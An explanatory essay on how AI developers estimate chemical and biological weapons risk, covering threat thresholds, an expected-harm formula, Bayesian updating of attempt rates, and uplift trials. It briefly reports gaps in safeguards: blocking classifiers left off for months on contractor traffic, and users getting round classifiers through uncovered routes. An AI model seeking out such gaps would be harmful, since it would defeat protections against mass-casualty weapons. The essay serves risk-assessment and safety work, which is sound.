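# Using evidence from legitimate model use and observed misuse attempts to update chemical and biological risk estimates

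## What a chemical or biological risk estimate contains

Developers of large language models publish assessments of how much their models could help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack. These assessments estimate CB risk, the expected harm from chemical or biological weapons to which an AI model contributes. Before release, developers base their estimates on tests. After release, they also see what scientists achieve with the model and what suspicious users ask of it, and either kind of observation can raise or lower the estimate.

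There is no long accident record from which to estimate this risk, as there is for aircraft. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote when explaining its safeguards that the possibility of AI helping individuals towards such weapons "remains uncertain and not yet empirically established". A developer therefore has to build the estimate from parts, some of which it knows far better than others.

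Much of the difficulty comes from dual use. The results of dual-use research can serve medicine or defence and also weapons, and a model that is good at helping with the first two will tend to be good at helping with weapons too. Anthropic's account of its Frontier Red Team, which probes its models for dangers, gives the example of Benchling, which uses Claude to help researchers structure data and generate insights faster. It adds that malicious actors could misuse the same capabilities. Dual use also makes it harder for a developer to judge how people are using its model after release. Dustin Volz of the New York Times reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company had stopped work by several scientists without being able to tell whether their purpose was legitimate.

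Risk depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the other tools available to them. A model that only repeats textbook information provides no uplift, even if its output looks alarming. Uplift can mean doing the same work faster or doing work that was previously out of reach, and these have very different consequences. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a study of 2025 models, cited by Anthropic, that measured an uplift of 1.42 times. He is not very worried by this figure because he expects AI to speed up nearly all mental work. He worries instead about AI helping people do work they could not have done at all without it.

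### Two threat models

Anthropic divides chemical and biological risk into two categories. CB-1 is its threshold for models that significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The company's April 2026 documentation, as given in hugobowne's *CB Threat Models*, uses an undergraduate science or engineering degree as the example of basic training, and covers deploying the weapons as well as making them. Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026) summarises a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive. He fears that a capable model could walk anyone through knowledge that has so far belonged to a small number of highly trained experts.

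CB-2 is the higher threshold, for novel weapons. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) describes the actors as moderately resourced, including teams with expert backing, and the possible damage as far beyond that of COVID-19. The company calls this "an inherently uncertain threat model". Since August 2026, the threshold has depended on whether a model can functionally substitute for scarce human expertise, which is narrower than the previous test of whether it gives significant help.

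The split rests on a judgement about who gains from AI. Anthropic presumes that a well-resourced group could already make known weapons, so a model would add little to that ability, but that a novel weapon would be difficult even for such a group. Mowshowitz mostly rejects the distinction. He argues that making a feasible task much easier still matters, and that defining a group as well-resourced already assumes it would have succeeded. The objection has some force for groups near the boundary, which have money and a few trained people but lack one particular skill. They do not fit the CB-1 picture of a novice, and they may have no interest in novel weapons.

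OpenAI uses two similar levels. As *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* paraphrases them, a model has High capability if it can substantially assist novices in creating or obtaining dangerous weapons, and Critical capability if it can substantially assist experts in developing novel threats. High roughly corresponds to CB-1 and Critical to CB-2, but each company writes and applies its own definitions, so a finding under one scheme does not automatically carry over to the other.

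All four levels describe what a model can do, not how likely harm is. A threat that a model is less able to assist can therefore get a higher risk rating. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet give well-resourced actors uplift towards novel weapons. It nevertheless rated the risk from novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty, and the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible", although it already applied its enhanced protections against known weapons to the model. The larger possible harm from novel weapons and the more limited knowledge about them would explain the higher rating, and so would the safeguards, which Anthropic had built mainly for known weapons.

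### How the factors combine

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic* (2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, describes the chemical and biological threat model there as less formalised than the one for misaligned AI. Written out, the reasoning behind such an estimate has roughly this shape:

expected harm = N × a × p × u × H

Here N is the number of people or groups with a motive and some minimum of means, a is the chance that each makes an attempt within the period, p is the chance that an attempt produces a working weapon, u is the chance that somebody uses the weapon or lets it escape, and H is the harm that follows.

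AI enters chiefly through p. Let p₀ be the chance of success with the other tools available, and p₁ the chance with free use of the model. The difference, p₁ − p₀, is the uplift. Safeguards such as blocking classifiers (separate models that read traffic in real time and stop dangerous exchanges) let through only a share of the assistance, s. The actual chance of success is then p₀ + s(p₁ − p₀), and the part of the expected harm that the model adds is:

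N × a × s × (p₁ − p₀) × u × H

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 potential actors, each with a 2% chance of trying to build a weapon, and that half of all finished weapons are used. Each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a weapon without the model and a 5% chance with unrestricted use of it. The chance of an attack is then about 1% without the model and about 5% with the model and no safeguards. If safeguards let through a tenth of the model's assistance, the chance is about 1.4%. The model is as capable as before and would cross the same threshold, but its contribution to the risk falls from 4 percentage points to 0.4.

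That gives s a large effect on the estimate, and s can change without anyone attacking the safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in which Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on traffic from outside contractors, so they stopped nothing on that channel, however strong they were elsewhere. Mowshowitz reasonably infers that a person who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have used a route they didn't cover.

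The choice of baseline matters as much. Anthropic reports both marginal risk, which is the risk its systems add beyond that from other developers' systems, and absolute risk, which is the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. In the formula, a marginal estimate includes rival models among the tools that determine p₀. If a rival offers the same help without safeguards, the marginal risk falls towards zero while the danger to the public stays the same. A developer could therefore report a falling marginal risk just because its competitors had become less careful.

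Two of the formula's simplifications are questionable. First, it assumes that safeguards reduce uplift in proportion to the answers they block, so that a tenth of the answers gives a tenth of the uplift. Anthropic thinks sustained interaction with a model raises risk more than a single exchange does, and on that view interrupting a long project removes most of its value. Mowshowitz agrees that this is likely but points out that an actor may face only one or a few obstacles, and a single answer might remove the most important one. Second, the formula lets a stay fixed while p rises, though people are more likely to attempt what they expect to achieve.

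The kinds of evidence available to a developer bear on different factors:

| Factor | Tests before release | Legitimate use | Misuse attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors (N) | Nothing | Almost nothing | A minimum, from the actors noticed |
| Chance that each tries (a) | Nothing | Almost nothing | Some evidence, mixed up with N |
| Chance of success (p) | The main source, under artificial conditions | What skilled people achieve on real projects | Where attempts stall; seldom how they would have ended |
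| Chance of use (u) | Nothing | Nothing | Stated intentions, at most |
| Harm (H) | Little | Little | The kind of weapon sought |
| Share let through (s) | How well safeguards resist hired attackers | How often safeguards stop honest work | How much help suspicious users got before anyone acted |

Legitimate use, meaning use for a beneficial or ordinary purpose, is most informative about CB-2, the threat model that involves expert-backed teams. The researchers who use a model for the most demanding work resemble those teams in skill and equipment, so how much the model helps them is a fair guide to how much it could help a hostile team. Legitimate use is less informative about CB-1, because a trained biologist's success does not show what a beginner could do.

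Misuse attempts, which are efforts to get a model's help towards a weapon whether or not the model gives it, are the only evidence in the table about actors. Even so, a developer observes only something like the product N × a, reduced by the chance of noticing each attempt. Ten detected cases might come from a few dozen determined people or from a thousand who are mostly idle. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers activity in seven areas, including biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All but one of the misuse cases involved models below the company's most capable classes. Evidence about who tries therefore comes mostly from models weaker than those whose uplift is most in question.

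A developer has to estimate the chance of use and the scale of harm from other sources, namely the history of weapons programmes and terrorism and the judgement of specialists.

### The August 2026 ranges for novel weapons

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) updated the CB-2 threshold and, according to Mowshowitz, gave numerical estimates for several factors. His account of the 186-page report is second-hand, and he apologises in advance for any errors of interpretation, so the figures are best treated as a worked example of the method. He reports a 1–10% chance that each threat actor makes an attempt and a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, which here means producing something much worse than COVID-19. Given success, the chance of use is 5–20% per decade, mostly from deliberate use.

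For a single actor making a single attempt, multiplying the low ends gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 200,000. Multiplying the high ends gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 500.

Mowshowitz gives a high-end total of 1 in 50 per decade, and says that Anthropic compares this with other estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. Each total is exactly ten times the corresponding product, which suggests that the calculation assumes about ten actors, though five actors with two attempts each would give the same result. Mowshowitz asks how many actors there are supposed to be and how many attempts each can make. The answer matters because doubling the number of attempts doubles the total.

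The top of the range is 400 times the bottom. The estimates for attempt and success each vary by a factor of ten, and the estimate for use varies by a factor of four. The best single figure depends on how one treats this uncertainty. The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is 1 in 1,000 per decade for ten actors. If the factors are independent and every value within each factor's range is equally likely, the average is about 1 in 260. CB risk is an expectation, so an average is the relevant kind of figure, and it depends mostly on the upper part of the range. Evidence that rules out the highest values would therefore lower the estimate much more than evidence that rules out the lowest values would raise it.

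Expected financial losses are large even when the probabilities are small. Mowshowitz endorses an estimate that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. The top of the August range, 1 in 50 per decade, is about 0.2% a year. Anthropic anticipates at least ten times the damage of COVID-19 from such an event, so the expected loss at the top of the range is also hundreds of billions of dollars a year. At the bottom it is 400 times smaller, perhaps a billion dollars a year. A government might reasonably respond quite differently to those two numbers.

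Anthropic argues that the catastrophe is highly unlikely because it requires several individually unlikely steps: a well-resourced attempt, success, and then deliberate or accidental deployment. Mowshowitz distrusts arguments of this form. He counts only three steps, and says Anthropic itself thinks the first is probably already under way. Accidental deployment has happened before, and he calls the 5–20% range for deployment "crazy low". Even without AI, he would not put the risk of catastrophe as low as 0.2% a year.

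His more technical objection is that the chance of an attempt and the chance of success may not be independent. An actor that expects to succeed is more likely to try, so a model that improves the odds of success may raise both. If the chance of success rises from 1% to 10% and nothing else changes, the risk grows tenfold, but if the chance of an attempt also rises from 1% to 10%, the risk grows a hundredfold. Multiplying separate ranges gives a range that includes this outcome, but it hides how easily one change could move the estimate most of the way from the bottom of that range to the top.

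An estimate that uses the chance of use "per decade" and stops at ten years also leaves out much of the harm that a success would eventually cause, because a finished weapon still exists after that. If the chance of use stays at 5–20% in each decade, the chance over three decades is between 14% and 49%.

It is also unclear how much of the total is due to AI. Mowshowitz asks whether the chance of success depends on the uplift that a model provides. It must, and a range of 1–10% without separate values for p₀ and p₁ describes the danger from such weapons in general. To estimate the harm that a model contributes, Anthropic would need the difference between p₀ and p₁.

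### Why tests leave the estimate wide

Tests mainly provide evidence about the success factor and the strength of safeguards. They do not come close to determining the chance of success exactly. Even if they did, the August range would still span a factor of 40, because the attempt and use factors would be just as uncertain.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks, meaning closed-ended questions with automatic grading, made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Benchmarks are useful because outsiders can compare results between companies and over time. For most other evaluations, the companies publish too little for anyone to tell what a given result means.

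A low benchmark score is reassuring because it is evidence that a model lacks the knowledge tested, but a score near the ceiling does not show whether the model knows just enough to pass or much more. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not shown that the model was dangerous, but it switched on stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, as a precaution because rising scores meant it could no longer rule out the danger.

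The CB-2 estimate relies mainly on human judgement instead. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines the public evidence for one of Anthropic's later models and agrees that it probably falls short of the threshold, but has concerns about how the company reached that conclusion. Most of the case depends on experts finding that the model lacked strategic judgement and expert-level ideas. The evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic had also disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological evidence, although it had arranged third-party review for other risks.

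One automated test in the same set, a biological sequence design task, raises the problem of elicitation, which is whether testers got the best performance the model is capable of. Human participants had two to three hours. The model had two hours to use tools, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), worth about $50. The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They judge that higher scores are still possible on the task, so a larger allowance might well have raised the model's score, and a determined group would spend more than $50.

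Interpreting a test result also depends on theories about laboratory work. People often discount high scores because laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn at the bench and rarely write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenge this reasoning in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who successfully carried out complex chemical work for an attack, and argue that assessments which rely on tacit knowledge and inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security. One case shows that a lack of tacit knowledge can be overcome, but it is little evidence of how often that happens. Trials in which novices do laboratory work test this more directly than any quiz.

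Even perfect tests would leave the largest gap, because they don't measure who will use the capability. The people who take the tests are hired experts and volunteers, and their results don't show how many other people want a weapon or would use one.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, shows how much then depends on other assumptions. It uses a simple model to turn test results into a risk estimate, and fills in what the tests leave out from historical cases, expert opinion and the frequency of comparable events. Suppose AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the paper equates with 12,000 additional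 expected deaths a year. The paper's abstract on GovAI's website starts from the same 10 points but gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, with about 10,000 expected deaths. Dividing the expected deaths by the added probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic in the paper and 2 million in the abstract.

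## How an observation should change the estimate

A developer with an estimate this uncertain needs a consistent way to revise it when something new comes in. Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20%, for example, corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. In this form the theorem is:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

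The prior odds are the odds that a hypothesis is true before the observation. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes tests of the method at the US Central Intelligence Agency, where he worked as an analyst. One of his examples is a report that a foreign country has moved troops to a border. If such a report is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the odds of war double. The analysts in the tests had to estimate the likelihood of war only at the start. For each new piece of evidence, they judged how probable it would be under each hypothesis, and a computer updated the odds. Zlotnick cites psychological research suggesting that people are better at judging single pieces of evidence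 than at weighing all of it together.

### When an observation is informative

Suppose a developer does not offer its model in a certain region, and notices that a biologist there is hiding their location to get access. Suppose also that 90% of hostile researchers in the region hide their location, and so do 60% of ordinary ones, who have no other way to use the model. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. If 1 in 10,000 researchers there is hostile, the observation raises the chance that this one is hostile to about 1 in 6,700. A developer that blocked everyone who hid their location would therefore block almost only ordinary researchers. If 90% of both groups hid their location, the ratio would be 1, and the observation should not change the estimate.

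With these numbers, open use of the model is stronger evidence about whether a researcher is hostile than hiding is. Only 10% of hostile researchers would use the model openly, compared with 40% of ordinary ones, so observing open use divides the odds of hostility by four. A developer that records hiding but not open use loses that evidence.

The ratio also depends on what the alternative hypothesis includes. Zlotnick imagines a large country that threatens a small neighbour for weeks and then moves troops to the border. "No invasion" could mean that the large country will leave its neighbour alone, or that it will apply every pressure short of invasion. The threats have practically ruled out the first possibility by the time the troops move, and the troop movements are almost as likely if the country is only applying pressure as if it is going to invade. The likelihood ratio is then close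 to 1, although in hindsight the movements will look like an obvious warning.

When a developer reviews a suspicious account, "not hostile" covers a similar mixture, including vaccine researchers, students, novelists, and people testing the model's safeguards. A request that would be very odd from a vaccine researcher may be exactly what a safeguard tester would send. The developer can judge the ratio only after working out which of these people are plausible in that case.

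### Where the starting estimate comes from

For chemical and biological attacks, the prior, or starting estimate, has to come from past incidents and expert judgement, because Bayes' theorem does not supply it.

*Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* counts 390 such attacks in the Global Terrorism Database, less than 0.3% of all terrorist attacks recorded there. The 347 chemical attacks killed 921 people, and the 31 biological attacks killed nine.

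The chemical count of 347 gives a firmer starting rate than the biological count of 31. If events happen independently, the random error in a count is roughly its square root, which is about 5% of the chemical count and 18% of the biological one. The 95% confidence interval for the chemical rate therefore extends about 10% above and below the observed rate. For biological attacks, the interval for the underlying average runs from 21 to 44 over the same period, a factor of two. Death rates are even less certain. According to *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, five of the nine deaths came from the anthrax letters of 2001, so leaving out that one case would more than halve the rate.

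The chemical rate is less certain than 347 incidents would suggest, because the incidents are not independent. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) draws on another database, which records roughly 200 uses of chemical agents by terrorists between 1990 and 2020. Five organisations account for 100 of them, led by ISIS with 31. A rate that depends so heavily on a few groups is a weak guide to whether another group will begin using chemical agents. At least 90 of the uses involved toxic industrial materials, which are much easier to obtain than military agents and have generally killed fewer people. The record gives a reasonable starting rate for small chemical attacks, but CB-1 concerns weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

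The totals also depend on how incidents are defined and how thoroughly they are searched for. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Toxic Terror* (2016) cites a 1994 study that found more than 244 chemical and biological incidents since the First World War, 60% of them involving actual use. That study defined terrorism broadly enough to include deliberate contamination of food, water and drugs. The National Academies report about 400 chemical incidents for 1990–2020 alone, but only around half involved actual use. When the Center for Nonproliferation Studies built its own database, it started with 129 incidents from two earlier studies and added over 550 by searching news reports, collecting about 200,000 articles in 1999. Some of the additions may have been new events, but much of the growth probably came from more thorough searching.

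Databases can overcount too. The *Violent Non-State Actor Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear (CBRN) Data Portal*, run by the terrorism research consortium START, says that most earlier datasets treated all sources as equally reliable and did little to check that events had happened.

Terrorists have never caused an epidemic deliberately, so there are no past cases to count. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* therefore uses comparable events to estimate how often people would attempt it, counting at least a month of work as an attempt. The estimate is about 0.01 attempts a year per million science and engineering graduates when based on past cases of people who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they had been able to, and about 0.1 when based on the rate of publicly listed attempts to assassinate US presidents. Answers from a survey of 46 specialists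 and 22 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) ranged from 0.01 to 100.

The paper uses 0.03, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3, and gives the survey less weight because some answers looked unreasonably high. That is defensible, but anyone who trusted the survey more would begin with a much higher estimate.

### Updating a rate of attempts

Let λ be the true number of attempts each year. This is the product N × a from the formula for expected harm. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the developer notices a real attempt and recognises it as one. If attempts occur independently and at a steady rate, the number of sightings in a year follows a Poisson distribution with mean λd. The probability of exactly k sightings in T years is:

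e^(−λdT) × (λdT)^k / k!

The developer also needs a prior for λ. A convenient one is the Gamma(1,1) distribution, which is proportional to e^(−λ). It has a mean of one attempt a year and gives a 5% chance that the true rate is above three. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the sightings, and dropping everything that does not depend on λ, leaves:

λ^k × e^(−λ(1 + dT))

This is another Gamma distribution, and its mean is (1 + k) / (1 + dT). A year without sightings therefore lowers the estimate from 1 to 1/(1 + d). That is 0.53 a year if the developer catches 90% of attempts, but a 10% catch rate barely lowers it, to 0.91.

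| Estimated attempts per year | d = 0.9 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any observation | 1 | 1 |
| After one year with no sightings | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| After one year with five sightings | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| After ten years with five sightings each | 5.1 | 25.5 |
| Five sightings divided by d, with no prior | 5.6 | 50 |

Five observed attempts a year suggest about 6 actual attempts if detection is good and about 50 if it is poor. The estimates that include the prior are lower because a Gamma(1,1) prior treats 50 attempts a year as practically impossible, and many years of data are needed to overcome that. A developer with poor detection that sees five attempts in its first year should ask whether its prior was sensible.

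Counts alone cannot separate the rate of attempts, λ, from the fraction detected, d, because the probability of any given number of sightings depends only on their product. Ten attempts a year with half detected and 50 attempts with a tenth detected both produce five sightings a year on average, with the same variation from year to year. More years of counting would determine the product more precisely but would not distinguish these two situations. The developer needs outside information about d, for example from test cases it plants in its own traffic.

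The public record of ricin cases shows how large the gap might be. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* finds about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some of the specialists consulted for the paper felt strongly that more than ten people a year actually had such intentions. If they are right, the public record contains at most about 3% of cases. Their figure is an impression, but police do sometimes keep foiled plots quiet, and local forces don't have to report them.

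*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), a paper on computer security, describes how ignoring undetected events distorts an estimate. It considers a security control that stops 70% of attacks and does not detect the other 30%. If the control faces 1,000 attacks, its log will show 700 successes and no failures, because nothing recorded the 300 that got through. An analyst who starts with no opinion and updates on the log will conclude that the control stops 99.9% of attacks.

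The paper recommends starting from experts' judgement about what the control misses. This helps only while the log is short. If the experts' view centres on 70% and carries as much weight as ten observations, the same 700 entries still push the estimate to 99.6%. A more durable solution is to apply the experts' judgement to d, where it corrects every count, rather than to the success rate, where enough data will overwhelm it.

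Usage also affects the number of sightings. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) argues that raw counts of AI incidents combine how often harm occurs per unit of use, how much people use the systems, and how likely incidents are to be noticed and reported. If a developer's sightings rise by 20% while its users increase by 50%, and the share of attempts it detects (d) stays the same, attempts per user have fallen by a fifth. CB risk still rises, because it depends on the total number of attempts. But if the developer improved its monitoring during the same year, that total may not have changed.

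### What a run without events can rule out

Developers and governments often have to interpret the absence of an event. If n independent trials produce no events, the rule of three puts the chance of an event in each trial, p, below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

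If each attempt is detected with probability d and none is detected in T years, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/(dT) attempts a year. After one year with no detections, the limit is 3.3 attempts a year if d is 0.9 and 30 if d is 0.1.

Fifty years without a deliberate epidemic are only weak evidence about the yearly risk, since the rule puts the upper limit at 6%. GovAI's estimates for a lone attacker, 0.15% a year today and 1.0% with substantial help from AI, are both far below that, and ruling out 1% would take 300 years without an epidemic. The chance of fifty such years is 93% if the yearly risk is 0.15% and 61% if it is 1%, so they favour the lower figure by a ratio of only 1.5, the same as for the biologist who hid their location. Most of those years also came before capable AI models existed, so they are evidence about the risk without AI.

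The rule only works if the trials are independent. Suppose testers send 300 dangerous requests to a model and its safeguards stop them all. The rule gives a failure rate below 1%. But if the 300 requests are rewordings of ten basic ones, and the safeguards treat all versions of a request alike, the testers have really run ten trials. The limit is then about 26%. (The exact calculation gives this figure, as the rule of three is less accurate for small numbers.)

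Attempts can also come in clusters. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s. Suppose that attempts to build a weapon average one a year. If they occur independently, the chance of three years without one is 5%. If they come in waves of about ten, with a one in ten chance of a wave each year, that chance is 73%, so three quiet years should not be reassuring.

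Evidence about a changing situation also loses value with age. Zlotnick's example is the Soviet assurance in the summer of 1962 that military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. An analyst who believed the assurance still should not have relied on it indefinitely, because governments change their minds. Similarly, observing few misuse attempts with last year's model is weak evidence about this year's model if the new one is much more capable or attracts different users.

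### Which factor an observation changes

Suppose a user asks for help with a weapon and a blocking classifier stops the exchange. This is evidence both that people are trying, so λ should rise, and that the safeguards work, so the share of assistance they let through, s, should fall. If the estimate of λ goes from 1 to 2 and the estimate of s goes from 0.3 to 0.1, their product drops from 0.3 to 0.2. The expected harm falls by a third even though the estimated rate of attempts has doubled. With different starting values, the same event could have raised the expected harm, so a developer that tried to update its overall risk estimate directly would have to guess whether to raise or lower it.

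*CENTRY* (2026) makes a related criticism of methods for monitoring AI systems in use. These methods can detect that risk has passed a threshold, but they do not estimate where the risk comes from or keep a running estimate for each source. With only such an alarm, a developer could not tell whether it needs stronger safeguards or is simply seeing more attempts.

Trials that measure uplift, for example, provide evidence about one factor. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with a little scientific training to plan attacks in a simulated exercise. One group planned with a model from the start, another had only public tools such as internet search, and a third planned without the model and then revised its plans with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written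 them. The researchers confirmed a material uplift for radiological weapons, but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones.

For chemical and biological weapons, this result should lower the estimate of uplift, p₁ − p₀. It is direct evidence only about planning, because nobody did any laboratory work. It should not change λ. The size of the change depends on how likely the trial was to find a real effect. Suppose it had a 50% chance of detecting real uplift and a 5% chance of reporting uplift when there was none. A negative result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.95, which roughly halves the odds that the model provides uplift. With a 90% chance of detection, the ratio would be about 0.1. Gupta and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by the research organisation RAND, which found no significant difference between teams with and without a language model. That trial had only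 15 teams, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

Factors that are estimated separately can still affect one another. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* assumes that if AI made science graduates much more likely to succeed, twice as many of them would try. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, discuss Bayesian networks as a way to handle such links. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which factors depend on which, with probabilities attached, and new results from tests or real incidents can update any part of it. Evidence of uplift would then also raise the estimated rate of attempts, by a stated amount that others can dispute. A network needs many probabilities, however, and Jackson and colleagues warn that it is difficult to get well-calibrated ones from experts.

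Some events change the risk without being a sign of it. Zlotnick discusses President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against placing missiles in Cuba. Kennedy presumably hoped the warnings would make the missiles less likely, but an analyst applying the formula mechanically might raise the odds, reasoning that he was more likely to give such warnings if the missiles were coming. A developer's announcement that its new model is dangerously capable poses the same problem, since it might deter some people from attempting misuse and give others the idea. Zlotnick suggests imagining that the odds were even before the event, judging directly what they would be afterwards, and using that answer as the likelihood ratio.

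### Counting each event once

Analysts can multiply likelihood ratios only if each item of evidence adds something new. Suppose a developer publishes an account of a misuse attempt, a newspaper covers it, and an incident database lists it. If the attempt has a likelihood ratio of 5, treating the three reports as separate evidence gives 5 × 5 × 5, or 125. The correct figure is close to 5, because the newspaper and the database would probably have repeated the developer's account whether or not it was right. Double counting also inflates estimates of the number of attempts. If a developer that detects a tenth of attempts counts one person's five accounts as five attempts, it will estimate 50 attempts a year instead of ten.

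First reports are often wrong, so a second report helps if its author checked the facts independently. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening if a hypothesis is true and a 5% chance if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. If reports are wrong one time in ten, whether or not the event happened, the likelihood ratio for a report of the event is only about 3.6, because many of the reports that arrive when the hypothesis is false are mistakes. Confirmation from an independent source would bring the ratio much closer to 10.

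Zlotnick points out that people tend to judge a report's accuracy by whether they already believe the hypothesis it supports. An analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never be so foolish as to send missiles to Cuba would also doubt the refugees who claimed to have seen them. Judging reports this way counts the prior twice, once as the starting odds and again as a reason to dismiss the evidence.

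Experts' estimates can also be less independent than they look. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the GovAI estimate, and their median for the current risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker was 0.1% a year, close to the paper's 0.15%. But they had read a draft with the author's figures and reasoning before giving their own. This may have anchored them, as the paper notes, so their agreement is weaker support than 11 independent estimates would have been.

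### The objection that the numbers are falsely precise

Critics of this approach say it turns guesses into figures that look like measurements. Nobody measured the Gamma(1,1) prior used above, yet it produced estimates to two decimal places. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* notes that experts using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions, and that checking forecasts of very rare events against the past reveals little about how accurate the forecasts are. People who have used the method share some of these doubts. The CIA's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* acknowledges many limitations and describes its work on the Middle East, the most complex of its three studies, as less satisfying than the other two.

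Zlotnick reports a similar argument among intelligence analysts. Critics of numerical estimates said that analysts would never agree on exact figures. Supporters replied that analysts disagree just as much when they write "possibly" or "very likely", and that hidden disagreement is just as serious. The supporters are right, but their argument only supports using numbers in general and does not justify any particular prior.

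The better defence against the charge of false precision is to give ranges and test how much the estimate depends on the prior. For example, three people might all start by expecting an average of one attempt a year but differ in how sure they are. After a year with no sightings and 90% detection, a confident Gamma(10, 10) prior gives a new estimate of 0.92, Gamma(1, 1) gives 0.53, and a very uncertain Gamma(0.1, 0.1) gives 0.1. The same data produce estimates that differ by a factor of nine. A reader shown only the 0.53 could fairly object, but one who sees all three can tell that the result depends mostly on the prior.

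The same kind of test can show which guesses matter most. In the GovAI model, if graduates' success rate in the laboratory rises to 10% and nothing else changes, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If instead the share of graduates who try rises to one per million a year, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. A critic who thinks the total is too high can therefore focus on these two factors and whether they rise together.

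Giving estimates as ranges does not resolve the disagreement. Someone who started at the bottom of the August range for novel weapons, 1 in 20,000 per decade, would need about 15 independent observations, each favoring higher risk with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, to reach the top, 1 in 50. Few developers will collect that many in a year. Until they do, two careful people can agree on what every observation means and still recommend different safeguards because they started from different priors.

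## What legitimate scientific use shows about capability

Far more people use AI models for ordinary research than for weapons, so most of what a developer can observe after release is legitimate use. Treating that use as evidence about chemical and biological risk requires inferring that a model that helps with a real research task could also help with weapons work when the two require some of the same skills.

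In principle, a model's usefulness in legitimate research is evidence that it could help with misuse, because cells and chemicals behave the same way whatever the experimenter intends. But in any given case, the researcher might have managed without the model, or might have supplied the judgement that made its answers useful. The skills involved might not carry over to harmful work. The model might also have helped with everything except the physical work, which is often the hardest part.

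### Where the inference can fail

Help counts as uplift only if the researcher could not easily have got it elsewhere. Someone who asks a model for analysis code instead of asking a colleague saves time but does not gain an ability. The time saved can also be less than it seems. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report for which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT surveyed 637 scientists and analysed 15 million conversations with Gemini models. Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. A novice could not do much of that checking.

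Experts' successes are weak evidence of what a model contributed. Suppose 90% of experts who use a model finish their project if it can supply a step most people find hard, and 70% finish if it can't, because they already know the step. One expert's success then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3, in favor of the model being able to supply the step. If the figures for novices are 40% and 5%, one novice's success has a ratio of 8, which is about as much evidence as eight independent successes by experts.

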